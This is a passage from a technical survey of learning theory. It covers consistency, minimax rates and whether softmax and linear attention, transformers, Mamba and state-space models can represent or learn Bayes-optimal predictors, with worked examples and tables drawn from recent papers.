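Consistency can also fail, as *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020) shows for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A common initialisation sets all the biases to zero, which puts every kink in the network's output at zero. For some one-dimensional distributions, gradient descent does not move the kinks far enough to reach the data, so the network in effect performs linear regression even when the target is curved. Other weights would fit the curve, so the remaining gap to the Bayes risk is an optimisation error.

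Large networks can fit every training label exactly, including labels that are wrong by chance. This does not rule out consistency, because the harm depends on how many new inputs each noisy label affects. In the nearest-neighbour classifier, a noisy label determines the prediction for every new input closest to its training input, so the error can stay at 0.18 when R* is 0.1. By contrast, we can change a consistent k-nearest-neighbour classifier only at the exact training inputs, so that it matches their labels and has zero training error. If the inputs are continuous, a new input coincides with a training input with probability zero, so the change does not affect the risk.

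*Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves universal consistency for networks whose width or depth is at least n. The proof relies on only one property of the surrogate loss, that minimising it leaves no training example misclassified. The theorem applies to exact minimisers within suitably chosen classes of networks, not to every network that fits its training labels.

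### The slow-rate theorem

Universal consistency does not guarantee that the risk will be near the Bayes risk at any given sample size. Devroye and colleagues prove that for any method and any sample size n, there is a distribution with a Bayes risk of zero for which the method's expected error is close to 1/2.

To construct one, take K equally likely inputs and fix the label of each by a coin toss. The training data contain no information about the label of an input that is not among them, so on such inputs any method is wrong half the time, averaged over all possible labellings. The average error is therefore at least

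½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

and at least one labelling must be as bad as the average. With a million examples and 100 million possible inputs, the bound is 0.495.

This bad distribution depends on n, and a consistent method would eventually learn it. The slow-rate theorem gives each learning method a single distribution that is hard at every sample size. For any learning method and any decreasing sequence a₁, a₂, … that tends to zero and starts no higher than 1/16, there is a distribution with a Bayes risk of zero on which the method's expected error is at least a_n for every n. The construction again uses coin-toss labels, but with infinitely many inputs, whose probabilities fall so slowly that the unseen inputs always have enough total probability to keep the expected error at or above a_n. With the sequence 1/(16(1 + log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ n))), for example, the expected error would be at least 3.1% after a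 billion examples and at least 2% after 10⁹⁹.

Restricting the distribution of the inputs does not guarantee a rate, because the theorem also holds when X is uniform between 0 and 1. It holds even if η must be infinitely differentiable, since such a function can still oscillate arbitrarily fast. A guaranteed rate requires a numerical limit on how quickly η can change, and data alone cannot confirm that limit.

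### What smoothness buys

Hölder smoothness sets such a limit. For α between 0 and 1, a conditional mean m is α-smooth if

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ M‖x − x′‖^α

for all pairs of inputs and a fixed constant M. With α = 1 the slope is limited. Larger values of α limit higher derivatives in the same way, so α = 2 limits how quickly the slope can change.

Suppose we estimate m by averaging the targets in cells of width h. For α up to 1, the squared error from variation within a cell is of order h^(2α). The error from noise is of order 1/(nhᵈ), because each cell contains about nhᵈ examples. Narrower cells reduce the first error and increase the second. They balance when h is of order n^(−1/(2α+d)), which gives an excess risk of order

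n^(−2α/(2α+d))

For larger α, fitting a polynomial near each input gives the same formula. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can make the worst excess risk over all α-smooth functions fall faster. *Minimaxity and Efficiency in Exponential Family Regression* (2025) traces the theory back at least to a 1980 paper by Stone.

Halving the excess risk at this rate takes 2^(1 + d/(2α)) times as much data.

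| Smoothness α | Data needed to halve the excess risk, d = 2 | Data needed to halve the excess risk, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 2,048 times |
| 2 | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 2.1 times | 4 times |

In a well-specified parametric class, the excess risk is proportional to 1/n, so doubling the data halves it. The growth in the data needed as the dimension d increases is called the curse of dimensionality. With smoothness α = 1, cutting the excess risk to a tenth takes 100 times as much data in two dimensions and 10¹¹ times as much in twenty. These figures describe the worst function in the class, and the rate omits constant factors, which exact learning curves can provide for particular models.

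Classification is easier than estimating η. If a classifier thresholds an estimate of η at 1/2, its excess error is at most twice the square root of the estimate's excess squared loss. Devroye and colleagues prove that for a consistent estimate, the excess error always falls faster than this square root, because the estimate only has to be on the right side of 1/2.

### Minimax rates for transformers

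*Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* (2025) lists earlier proofs that deep feedforward networks, recurrent networks and other neural networks attain minimax rates. Results for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, came later. A transformer receives a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and its attention layers combine information from different positions. The 2025 paper derives convergence rates for standard transformers, which use softmax attention, by approximating the target with a function that is constant on each cell of a grid. It leaves open whether this method can benefit from a smoother target.

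Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^(s,λ) Targets*, prove that standard transformers attain the minimax rate for any smoothness α, apart from a factor of (log n)². The feedforward layers grow with the data, while the number of attention parameters stays fixed. The dimension d in the rate is the number of tokens times the number of values per token. With 1,000 tokens of one value each and α = 1, halving the excess risk at this rate would take 2⁵⁰¹ times as much data, so smoothness alone cannot explain how transformers learn from long inputs.

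*Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) studies in-context learning, where the n examples are part of the input and the weights stay fixed. Its transformer uses gradient descent to fit a polynomial to the examples near the query. It needs about log n steps, and its number of parameters also grows like log n, whereas earlier constructions needed a power of n. Pretraining requires somewhat more than n^(2α/(2α+d)) sequences, each with its own regression function. The proof uses a simplified linear form of attention, but Ching and colleagues state that it extends to softmax attention with minor changes.

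Both of these 2026 results apply to the transformer with the lowest training loss. Ching and colleagues note that finding it is typically intractable, so the theorems do not account for optimisation error. Attaining the minimax rate is also weaker than attaining the finite-data Bayes risk. When the regression functions come from a known prior, the optimal predictor can do much better than the worst case over all smooth functions.

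Berner and colleagues note that classical theory does not explain why deep learning appears to avoid the curse of dimensionality. One possible explanation is that real inputs vary in fewer dimensions than the number of measurements. Ching and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Shen and others in which transformers adapt to inputs on a low-dimensional surface. If twenty measurements all depend smoothly on two underlying quantities and α = 1, a method that adapts in this way needs about 4 times as much data to halve its excess risk, rather than 2,048 times as much.

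## Which architectures can represent the Bayes predictor?

Universally consistent methods approach the Bayes predictor by letting the model grow with the data. On some tasks, though, a small model of fixed size can represent the Bayes predictor exactly. We can check this for a given model by writing out the true conditional distribution and comparing it with the formula the model computes.

### Two Gaussian classes

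Logistic regression assigns the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))). Its log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the positive class's probability to the negative class's, are therefore the linear function w·x + b.

Suppose the positive class has probability π, and the inputs of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means m₁ and m₀ and covariance matrices Γ₁ and Γ₀. By Bayes' rule, the true log odds at x are

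log(π/(1 − π)) + log p₁(x) − log p₀(x)

where the logarithm of each Gaussian density is −½(x − m)ᵀΓ⁻¹(x − m) − ½ log det Γ plus a constant. If both classes have the same covariance Γ, the quadratic term −½xᵀΓ⁻¹x appears in both densities and cancels. The log odds are then linear in x, with

w = Γ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

b = log(π/(1 − π)) − ½(m₁ᵀΓ⁻¹m₁ − m₀ᵀΓ⁻¹m₀)

Logistic regression is therefore well-specified for this task, whatever the means and class frequencies.

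If the covariances differ, the term −½xᵀ(Γ₁⁻¹ − Γ₀⁻¹)x remains, and no choice of w and b can reproduce it. For example, if two equally common classes on a line both have mean zero but have standard deviations 2 and 1, the log odds of the wider class are 3x²/8 − log 2, so the Bayes classifier predicts that class when x is more than 1.36 from zero. The Bayes risk is 0.339 under classification error and 0.866 bits under log loss. The best logistic regression has w = 0, because the task is symmetric around zero and the log loss is convex. It predicts a probability of 1/2 everywhere, so its log loss is 1 bit and its predictions give no information about the class. Supplying x² as a second input makes the model well-specified again.

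### Softmax and linear attention

An attention layer scores each token in a sequence, converts the scores into weights, and returns a weighted sum of values computed from the tokens. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified layer with two trainable vectors, k and v. A token x_ℓ of dimension D has the score χ_ℓ = k·x_ℓ/√D and the value z_ℓ = v·x_ℓ/√D. In a standard layer, the scores also depend on a query vector, but this task does not need a learned one.

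Softmax attention gives token ℓ the weight

e^(χ_ℓ) / Σ_j e^(χ_j)

Softmax attention weights are positive and add up to one. Linear attention drops the softmax denominator and replaces e^(χ_ℓ) with its first-order approximation, 1 + χ_ℓ. Its weights can be negative, and their sum varies with the length of the sequence. Many theoretical papers study linear attention instead of softmax attention because it is easier to analyse.

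### Single-location regression

Duranthon and colleagues compare the two on single-location regression, where the target depends on one token at a hidden position. The task has two hidden directions, k\* and v\*. For each example, we draw a sequence of L tokens and a uniformly random position ε. The target is y = v\*·x_ε/√D. Even a predictor given both directions is not given ε, so the Bayes risk is usually above zero.

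The task is a simple model of retrieval, such as finding one relevant fact in a long text. As motivation, Duranthon and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and others on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models with and without softmax attention performed about equally well on general language tests, but those with softmax attention were better at retrieval.

The tokens must contain some information about which one is relevant. The alignment of token ℓ with the first hidden direction is s_ℓ = k\*·x_ℓ/√D. In the "spiked" version, the relevant token's alignment has mean √ν, and the other alignments have mean zero. All have variance 1, and ν measures the strength of the signal. In the "max" version, all tokens come from the same distribution, and the relevant token is the one with the largest alignment.

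The posterior over positions in the spiked version follows from two Gaussian densities. An alignment of s is e^(√ν s − ν/2) times as likely for the relevant token as for an irrelevant one. Since all positions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(ε = ℓ | x) = e^(√ν s_ℓ) / Σ_j e^(√ν s_j)

The factor e^(−ν/2) is the same for every position, so it cancels and the posterior is a softmax of the alignments. Under squared loss, the Bayes predictor is the average of the possible targets v\*·x_ℓ/√D, weighted by this posterior. Softmax attention computes exactly this average when k = √ν k\* and v = v\*, so it attains the Bayes risk.

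The same cancellation made logistic regression well-specified for Gaussian classes. With two tokens, the posterior probability of the first position is a logistic function of √ν(s₁ − s₂). If the relevant token also had a larger variance along k\*, the log-likelihood ratio would contain s², and a softmax of linear scores could not reproduce the posterior. Duranthon and colleagues prove optimality for any version of the task in which the log ratio of two positions' posterior probabilities is proportional to the difference between their alignments. The max version is a limiting case.

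### The risk of linear attention

The target has variance 1, so always predicting zero has a risk of 1. The Bayes risk is one minus the average posterior probability of the true position. For the spiked version with sequences of length L, Duranthon and colleagues derive a minimum risk for linear attention of

1 − (L + ν(L − 1)) / (L² + ν(L − 1))

The table evaluates both formulas for two tokens.

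| Signal strength ν | Softmax attention (Bayes risk) | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.100 |

As the signal grows, the Bayes risk falls exponentially, but the risk of linear attention falls only in proportion to 1/ν.

In the max version, the tokens determine the position, so the Bayes risk is zero. Softmax attention approaches it as k becomes longer, because the weight on the best-aligned token tends to one. The minimum for linear attention is

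1 − (1 + f(L)²)/L

where f(L) is the expected maximum of L independent standard normal variables. This gives 0.34 for 2 tokens, 0.66 for 10 and 0.93 for 100, so on long sequences linear attention is barely better than always predicting zero.

The correct weights are one for the best-aligned token and zero for the rest, but the best linear attention gives token ℓ the weight (1 + f(L)s_ℓ)/L, where s_ℓ is the token's alignment and L is the number of tokens. With 10 tokens, f(L) is 1.54, so a token with alignment 1.54 gets a weight of 0.34 and a token with alignment zero gets 0.10. Making the linear weights more sensitive to alignment would raise the weight on the best-aligned token but also add more noise from the other nine.

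Linear attention has a second disadvantage when the length varies. Suppose there is no positional signal and the length L is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The Bayes predictor averages the values of all the tokens. Softmax attention does the same when k = 0, because every weight is then 1/L, and the resulting risk is 1 − E[1/L] = 0.39. Linear attention has to use the same weight at every length, and the best one, 1/2, gives a risk of 1 − 1/E[L] = 0.50. With this weight, linear attention returns only half the target on a one-token sequence, where softmax attention returns it exactly.

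Duranthon and colleagues also tested two other ways of computing the attention weights. One applies a bounded S-shaped function to each score separately. The other keeps softmax's normalisation but replaces the exponential with log(1 + e^χ), which grows only linearly for large scores. Both had risks between those of linear and softmax attention. Varying the sequence length made the first perform worse but not the second. The second had a larger gap to softmax on longer sequences. Both the normalisation and the exponential therefore contribute to softmax's optimality on this task.

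These minima for linear attention apply to a restricted set of parameters, in which k is uncorrelated with v\*, v with k\*, and k with v. In high dimensions, random starting values almost satisfy these conditions, and if the starting values satisfy them exactly, gradient descent preserves them. A numerical search outside the set found other local minima with higher risk, but there is no proof that the minimum within the set is the lowest overall.

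The restriction affects only the size of the gap, and some gap would remain without it. For sequences of a given length, the output of linear attention is a polynomial of degree at most two in the token coordinates. With two or more tokens and a positional signal, the Bayes predictor is not a polynomial, and polynomials of bounded degree cannot come arbitrarily close to it.

### Single-location regression with finite data

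With limited data, a learner must estimate k\* and v\*, and the relevant benchmark is the finite-data Bayes risk. Duranthon and colleagues calculate the test risk when the number of examples N and the dimension D both grow with N/D fixed. They use the replica method, a standard but not fully rigorous technique from statistical physics, and its predictions closely matched simulations with a local optimiser.

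For sequences of three tokens, softmax attention had a lower test risk than linear attention in every setting tested, but it was no longer optimal. Minimising the training loss yields a single k and a single v, whereas the optimal predictor averages over all directions that remain plausible, just as the optimal forecast for the unknown coin averaged over both biases. The gap between softmax attention and the finite-data Bayes risk closes as N/D grows. At some values of N/D there is also a hard phase, in which the best known efficient algorithms cannot reach the finite-data Bayes risk.

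The training targets help locate the relevant tokens. Even without a positional signal, the relevant token's value under a roughly correct v tends to be closest to the known target. A learner can use this to improve its estimate of v\*. On a new sequence the target is unknown, so the learner can only average the values of all the tokens.

### Several hidden directions

Softmax attention can stop being optimal when the clue to the relevant token's position varies between sequences. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study a task in which each sequence has its own random combination of several hidden directions. The target is the whole relevant token. The model has several attention heads, each with its own vector k, and averages their outputs.

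Suppose the combined direction is one of H possibilities, and head h has the vector for possibility h. Let χ_hℓ be the score of token ℓ in that head. Summing over the possibilities gives the posterior

P(ε = ℓ | x) = Σ_h e^(χ_hℓ + b_h) / Σ_h Σ_j e^(χ_hj + b_h)

where the bias b_h accounts for the length of the direction and its prior probability. The denominator sums over all heads and tokens together. Standard softmax attention normalises each head separately, so a head has the same total weight whether or not its direction is present in the sequence. When it is absent, the head's scores are mostly noise, and its output pulls the average away from the relevant token.

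Sagitova and colleagues prove that standard softmax is generically suboptimal on this task. They propose "Bayes-softmax", which uses the shared denominator above and attains the Bayes risk. With this denominator, a head without any high scores has almost no influence on the output. Standard attention cannot suppress a head in this way, and learned head weights only partly solve the problem because they are the same for every sequence.

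### Softmax attention on Gaussian mixtures

In a standard attention layer, a token x has score xᵀUz for a query z, where U is a matrix, and another matrix V computes the values. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) show that this more general softmax attention also reduces to a linear rule for a long prompt of independent tokens from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance Γ. Weighting that distribution by e^(xᵀUz) shifts its mean to m + ΓUz without changing its shape, so the layer's output tends to V(m + ΓUz) as the prompt grows. This limit is linear in the query apart from a constant. They use it to extend results about linear attention to softmax attention, including results on learning linear regression in context.

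The difference reappears when the tokens form clusters. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, study the same limit for a mixture of Gaussians with a shared covariance. The output of a softmax head is then

VΓUz + V Σ_k α_k(z) m_k

where m_k is the centre of cluster k, and the weights α_k(z) are a softmax that depends on the query. The first term is linear in the query. The second is a weighted average of the cluster centres, in which the query determines the weights.

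Removing noise from a measurement requires both terms. Suppose a clean vector X comes from one of two clusters with variance γ² in every direction, and we observe Z = X + noise, where the noise has variance ξ² in every direction. The prompt consists of other noisy vectors from the same mixture. If the two centres are equally far from the origin, the Bayes predictor of X under squared loss is

γ²/(γ² + ξ²) · z + ξ²/(γ² + ξ²) · Σ_k β_k(z) m_k

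where β_k(z) is the posterior probability that the vector came from cluster k, again a softmax. With little noise, the prediction stays close to the observation. With a lot of noise, it moves towards the average of the centres.

Gabet and colleagues prove that one layer with two softmax heads computes this predictor exactly. A single head does so only if γ² = ξ². With the right U, the head's α_k equals β_k, but the same matrix V then multiplies both the observation and the average of the centres, which the predictor multiplies by different factors. They also show that no other U avoids this conflict. With two heads, the separate value matrices can supply both factors.

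Linear attention combines the clusters in the same proportions for every query. Its output, V E[xxᵀ]Uz, is a linear function of z, and stacking more linear layers gives another linear function. Gabet and colleagues prove that the excess risk of linear attention stays above a positive bound for any number of layers. For example, take two equally common clusters centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with γ = 1 and ξ = 2. The Bayes risk is 3.11, the best linear function has a risk of 3.66, and returning the noisy observation unchanged has a risk of 8.

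The exact result requires an unlimited prompt and centres at equal distances from the origin. If the distances differ, the posterior contains an offset for each cluster that standard attention scores cannot encode. The weights in the two-head construction also depend on the centres. Adding residual connections, which carry the query past the attention layer, removes that dependence. One set of weights then gives the Bayes predictor for every mixture of this kind with the same γ and ξ, because the layer takes the centres and proportions from the prompt.

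One softmax head can represent the Bayes log odds for two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the task that logistic regression solves. This task doesn't require the nonlinear term, which suitable weights can cancel or make constant.

### Markov chains and Mamba

Some prediction tasks require counting rather than selecting a relevant token. In a first-order Markov chain, the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Suppose that each sequence comes from a new chain with S symbols, and that the transition probabilities from each symbol follow a Dirichlet prior with parameter β, which is uniform when β = 1. If the current symbol has occurred n times before, and symbol j followed it n_j times, the posterior predictive probability of j is

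(n_j + β) / (n + Sβ)

This is add-constant smoothing, also called Laplacian smoothing. With two symbols and β = 1, a symbol that followed the current one in three of four cases gets probability 4/6.

*From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman et al., 2025) shows that a simplified version of Mamba can compute this predictor exactly. Mamba is a selective state-space model, a recurrent network that summarises the past in a fixed-size state and updates it by rules that depend on the input. At each step, it multiplies the old state by a factor a_t between 0 and 1 and adds a matrix computed from the latest tokens. A convolution determines how many recent tokens affect that matrix.

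The construction sets a_t to 1, so that the state never decays, and uses a convolution over two tokens. Each transition from one symbol to the next adds its own fixed matrix to the state, which makes the state a table of transition counts. The current symbol selects the relevant counts, and the output layer adds β to each. The simplified model then divides the results by their sum to get probabilities, whereas the full model uses a softmax.

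This method requires the convolution. Without it, each update would depend on only one token, and a state that adds up the updates could count symbols but not transitions. The sequences 01010 and 00110 would give the same state because each contains three zeros and two ones. With β = 1, however, the probability that the next symbol is 1 should be 3/4 after the first sequence and 1/2 after the second. In experiments by Bondaschi and colleagues, an otherwise complete Mamba model failed without its convolution, while a stripped-down model that kept it succeeded.

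In a chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. With two symbols there are 2^k possible contexts, each with its own counts, and a recurrent model has to store them all in its state. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that if its probabilities are always within ε of the optimum on long sequences, the state must contain at least

2^k (1 − 3ε) log(1/ε)

bits, however many layers the model has. For k = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is more than four million bits. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available instead of compressing them into a fixed state. The best known construction has three layers and a width that grows only linearly with k.

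Mamba can do better than transformers for short contexts. A trained one-layer Mamba closely matched add-constant smoothing. A two-layer transformer matched it less precisely, and a one-layer transformer failed to match it. Linear attention performed about as well as softmax attention on this task, so softmax's advantage in single-location regression does not carry over to every task.

Bondaschi and colleagues also trained Mamba on sequences in which a special symbol signals a switch to a new Markov chain. The Bayes predictor discards its old counts at each switch. The trained model did the same by setting a_t to zero at the special symbol and to one elsewhere.

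### A claim of optimality for selective state-space models

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, make a much broader claim. They consider systems with a hidden state z_t that changes over time and noisy observations x_t:

z_t = A z_(t−1) + w_t

x_t = C z_t + v_t

where w_t and v_t are Gaussian noise. When the parameters are known and the noise is independent over time, the Kalman filter gives the conditional mean of the hidden state:

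ẑ_t = Aẑ_(t−1) + K_t(x_t − CAẑ_(t−1))

The filter predicts the new state, then corrects that prediction by a multiple K_t of its difference from the observation. A recurrent network is well suited to this calculation because each estimate requires only the previous estimate and the new observation.

In the harder task that Zhang and Xing study, the parameters vary from one sequence to the next and the model must infer them. In their first theorem, they prove that a selective state-space model trained on many systems converges to the Bayes predictor, assuming that the model class is expressive enough and that training reaches a global minimum. Any architecture that met these assumptions would also converge to the Bayes predictor, since the conditional mean minimises squared loss. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer state-space models unless they are expressive enough. Zhang and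 Xing give a construction only for known parameters. When the parameters are unknown, the best correction depends on all the observations so far, but the update matrices in their simplified model depend only on the current one.

Their second theorem compares state-space models with transformers on a system with z_t = 0.9z_(t−1) + w_t and x_t = z_t + v_t, where successive values of the noise v_t have a correlation ρ close to 1. They conclude that transformers have a higher excess risk. But the lower bound covers only predictors that minimise squared loss over the context while treating the noise as independent. The predictor in the proof is

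(x₁ + … + x_k) / (k + λ)

a shrunken average that ignores the order of the observations.

With ρ = 0.95 and both w_t and v_t of variance 1, multiplying the latest observation by 0.9 gives a much better prediction than the average does. Its risk is 1.100, whereas the average tends to zero as the context grows, and its risk tends to 6.26. The Bayes risk is at least 1.0975, the variance of the new noise at each step, so multiplying by 0.9 is within 0.0025 of the optimum. A transformer can apply this rule by carrying the latest token through a residual connection. Zhang and Xing assert that softmax attention also "just pools observations", but they do not prove a lower bound for it.

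The experiments are similarly limited. The main baseline is one layer of linear attention without positional encoding, so it has no direct information about the order of earlier tokens. In a second experiment, on artificial text with hidden topics, Mamba predicted the next character more accurately than a transformer that had positional information but still only one attention layer. Since a one-layer transformer also failed to learn add-constant smoothing, this result may be due to the lack of depth rather than a general weakness of transformers.

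Goel and Bartlett (2023) show in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* that transformers can do more than average their observations. They construct a single softmax attention block whose estimates stay within any chosen distance of the Kalman filter's at all times. The block's attention scores measure how close earlier estimates are to the latest one, and making the softmax sharper brings the output closer to the filter's. The construction is for one known system, and it feeds each estimate back into the model as an input, which is a form of recurrence that a single pass over the observations lacks.

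Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, use a standard transformer without this feedback. They rewrite the Kalman filter as matrix operations that attention heads can approximate, then train transformers on sequences from randomly chosen systems. When the prompt included the system's parameters, the larger models' predictions closely matched the Kalman filter's. Performance remained strong when the prompt omitted the matrix A and the model had to infer it. With small models or short contexts, the predictions were closer to those of ridge regression and similar methods that do not track a hidden state. The behavior Zhang and Xing describe therefore resembles that of Akram and Vikalo's weakest transformers, but it is not a limit of the architecture.

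## Does training on many tasks turn a transformer into a Bayes predictor?

The constructions that show what an architecture can represent set its weights by hand, but in practice the weights come from training. Training on sequences from many different tasks can bring a transformer close to the posterior predictive, even though nobody gives it the prior or Bayes' rule, because no other forecast has a lower expected training loss. This result assumes that every sequence comes from a new task. If the same tasks recur, a different predictor minimises the training loss.

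### Why the posterior predictive minimises the training loss

For each training sequence, we draw parameters θ from a prior, generate symbols x₁, x₂, … from the source with those parameters, and train the network to predict every symbol from the ones before it. Each sequence has a different θ, so the weights can store only what the sequences have in common.

With the coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, a second head follows in 68% of training sequences that start with a head. This is the posterior predictive probability of a second head, so a network can learn it by matching a frequency in its training data.

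The same holds for any source. Let Q be the network's forecast and Q_B the posterior predictive. When θ is unknown, the next symbol after a given prefix has the distribution Q_B, so the log-loss identity gives

E[−log Q(x_(t+1))] = E[−log Q_B(x_(t+1))] + E[D(Q_B‖Q)]

where the averages run over the prior and the sequences. The network affects only the last term, which is zero only if Q equals Q_B after every prefix that can occur. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use this identity to measure a network's Bayes gap in bits. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, states the same result for prompts of labelled examples, where the posterior predictive is the unique minimiser.

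The minimum is over all possible predictors and an unlimited supply of tasks. A real network can still have approximation, estimation and optimisation errors.

### The Bayes-gap identity

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse regression under squared loss. For each prompt, they draw a task type, such as linear functions, and then a function f of that type. The prompt contains k examples with targets y = f(x) + noise, followed by a new input x. A predictor M estimates f(x), and its risk is the average of (f(x) − M)² over tasks, prompts and values of k from 1 to p.

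The Bayes predictor M_B is the posterior mean of f(x). Wakayama and Suzuki split the risk of any predictor into two parts:

R(M) = E[(M − M_B)²] + E[Var(f(x) | prompt)]

The first part is the Bayes gap, and they call the second the posterior variance. The proof applies the earlier squared-loss argument to each prompt. Write

f(x) − M = (f(x) − M_B) + (M_B − M)

and square both sides. For a given prompt the cross term again averages to zero, which leaves the posterior variance and (M_B − M)². Averaging over prompts gives the result. The posterior variance is the finite-data Bayes risk without the noise variance, since this risk measures the distance from f(x) and not from a noisy target.

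Suppose f is an unknown constant with a standard normal prior, and the noise has variance 1. The posterior mean is the sum of the k targets divided by k + 1, and the posterior variance is 1/(k + 1). A network that returns the average of the targets has a risk of 1/k. With four examples, its risk is 0.25, of which 0.20 is posterior variance and 0.05 is the Bayes gap. Better training can remove only the Bayes gap, because the posterior variance falls only when the prompt contains more examples.

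### A bound on the Bayes gap

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer. It converts each example into m features, averages these features over the examples, and passes the average and the new input to a feedforward network. After training on N prompts of length p, its average Bayes gap is at most of order

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of values in one example, counting the target, and α, between 0 and 1, is the smoothness of the Bayes predictor.

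The first term is an approximation error. In the proof, the features divide the space of possible examples into m overlapping cells, so their average is a smoothed histogram of the prompt, and more cells give a finer description. The second term is the estimation error from fitting roughly m parameters to pN training targets. The third depends only on the number of prompts. All the examples in a prompt share one function, so longer prompts cannot make up for training on few functions.

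The best choice of m balances the first two terms and gives

(pN)^(−2α/(2α+d)) + 1/N

The first part matches the minimax rate for an α-smooth function of d variables with pN examples. With five inputs and α = 1, halving this part takes 16 times as much data. Here d is the dimension of a single example, whereas the dimension in Lai and Sun's rate is that of the whole input sequence. The rate can depend on a single example's dimension because averaging discards the order of the examples, which carries no information when they are independent draws from one task.

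The bound leaves out a constant, L, that can grow with the length of the prompt. The bound assumes that moving every example by δ changes the Bayes prediction by at most Lδ^α. Suppose f is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise has variance 1. After k examples, the posterior mean is tanh(y₁ + … + y_k). When the targets sum to zero, moving each one by a small δ changes the prediction by about kδ, so with α = 1, L must be at least k. For such tasks, the bound is weaker for long prompts than the formula suggests.

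The simplified transformer also gives every example the same weight whatever the query, so the bound does not cover the softmax attention of ordinary transformers. Wakayama and Suzuki explain that softmax weights depend on the entire prompt, which makes the class of possible predictors much harder to control. Their theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest training loss, so it leaves out optimisation error.

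### How quickly a prompt reveals the task type

A second theorem concerns the posterior variance and holds for any architecture. When the prompt comes from a given type, the posterior variance is at most the minimax risk for that type plus

5B² [ ((1 − π)/π) e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) e^(−Ck) ]

where B is the largest possible value of |f(x)|, π is the prior probability of the true type and T is the number of types. D is the average evidence per example against a wrong type, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, and C is a positive constant that also depends on how much this evidence fluctuates.

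The decline is exponential because each example multiplies the odds of a wrong type by a likelihood ratio, which lowers the logarithm of those odds by at least D on average. The number of types, T, enters only as a multiplicative factor, so the number of examples needed to identify the type grows with log T.

The theorem assumes that the evidence each example provides against a wrong type doesn't fade as examples accumulate. This assumption fails when one type contains another. For example, if the true function is a straight line, a quadratic can fit it too. Each new example then provides less evidence against the quadratics, and their posterior probability falls only about as fast as 1/√k. This does little harm, because by then the quadratics give almost the same predictions as the line.

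### Experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer

Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory on a standard 12-layer transformer with softmax attention, modelled on GPT-2. Half of the tasks were linear functions of five inputs, and half were linear functions of the inputs' hyperbolic tangents. The functions' weights had Gaussian priors, so the Bayes predictor had an exact formula.

The number of training prompts ranged from 128 to 8,192, and the prompt length from 1 to 14. The Bayes gap generally fell as either increased. A curve of the form a + b(pN)^(−β) + c/N, fitted to all the results together, had an R² of 0.912, compared with 0.030 for a curve that used only N and 0.016 for one that used only p.

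This is good evidence that both quantities matter, but weaker evidence for the particular formula. The single-variable curves were unlikely to fit well because the other variable also changed across the results. A fairer comparison would have included a formula with separate terms for N and p. Wakayama and Suzuki treat the fit as support for the general trend, not the exponents.

With 12.8 million training prompts, the Bayes gap fell below 0.01. The network's error followed the Bayes predictor's error, and after three or four examples it was close to the error of a Bayes predictor that knew the task type. A harder experiment with three task types gave the mean squared errors below.

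| Noise standard deviation | Examples in prompt | Transformer | Bayes | Bayes, type known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

After five examples with little noise, the wrong types had an average posterior probability of only 0.001. Yet the Bayes error was eight times what it would have been if the type had been known. Even rare misidentifications can add a lot of error when the types make very different predictions, so near-certainty about the type does not guarantee that the remaining error comes from uncertainty within that type.

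### Sequences with shared structure

Independent regression examples are a simple case because their order doesn't matter. Feder and Urbanke compared transformers with the Bayes predictor on sequences where order matters. They call this predictor "informed Bayes" because it is given the source family and the prior but not the parameters of the current sequence.

Their simplest source is a coin. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on two biases was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayes predictors was 2.290 bits, and both differences had a standard error of 0.015. This agrees with theory, which predicts that total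 regret is about 1 bit for identifying one of two coins and about 3.3 bits for learning an arbitrary bias over a sequence of this length.

The other sources are Markov chains with up to 64 symbols. In the chains that Bondaschi and colleagues used, the symbols that followed A gave no information about what would follow B. Feder and Urbanke made the transition probabilities for different symbols depend on each other, so a good predictor has to pool observations from different contexts.

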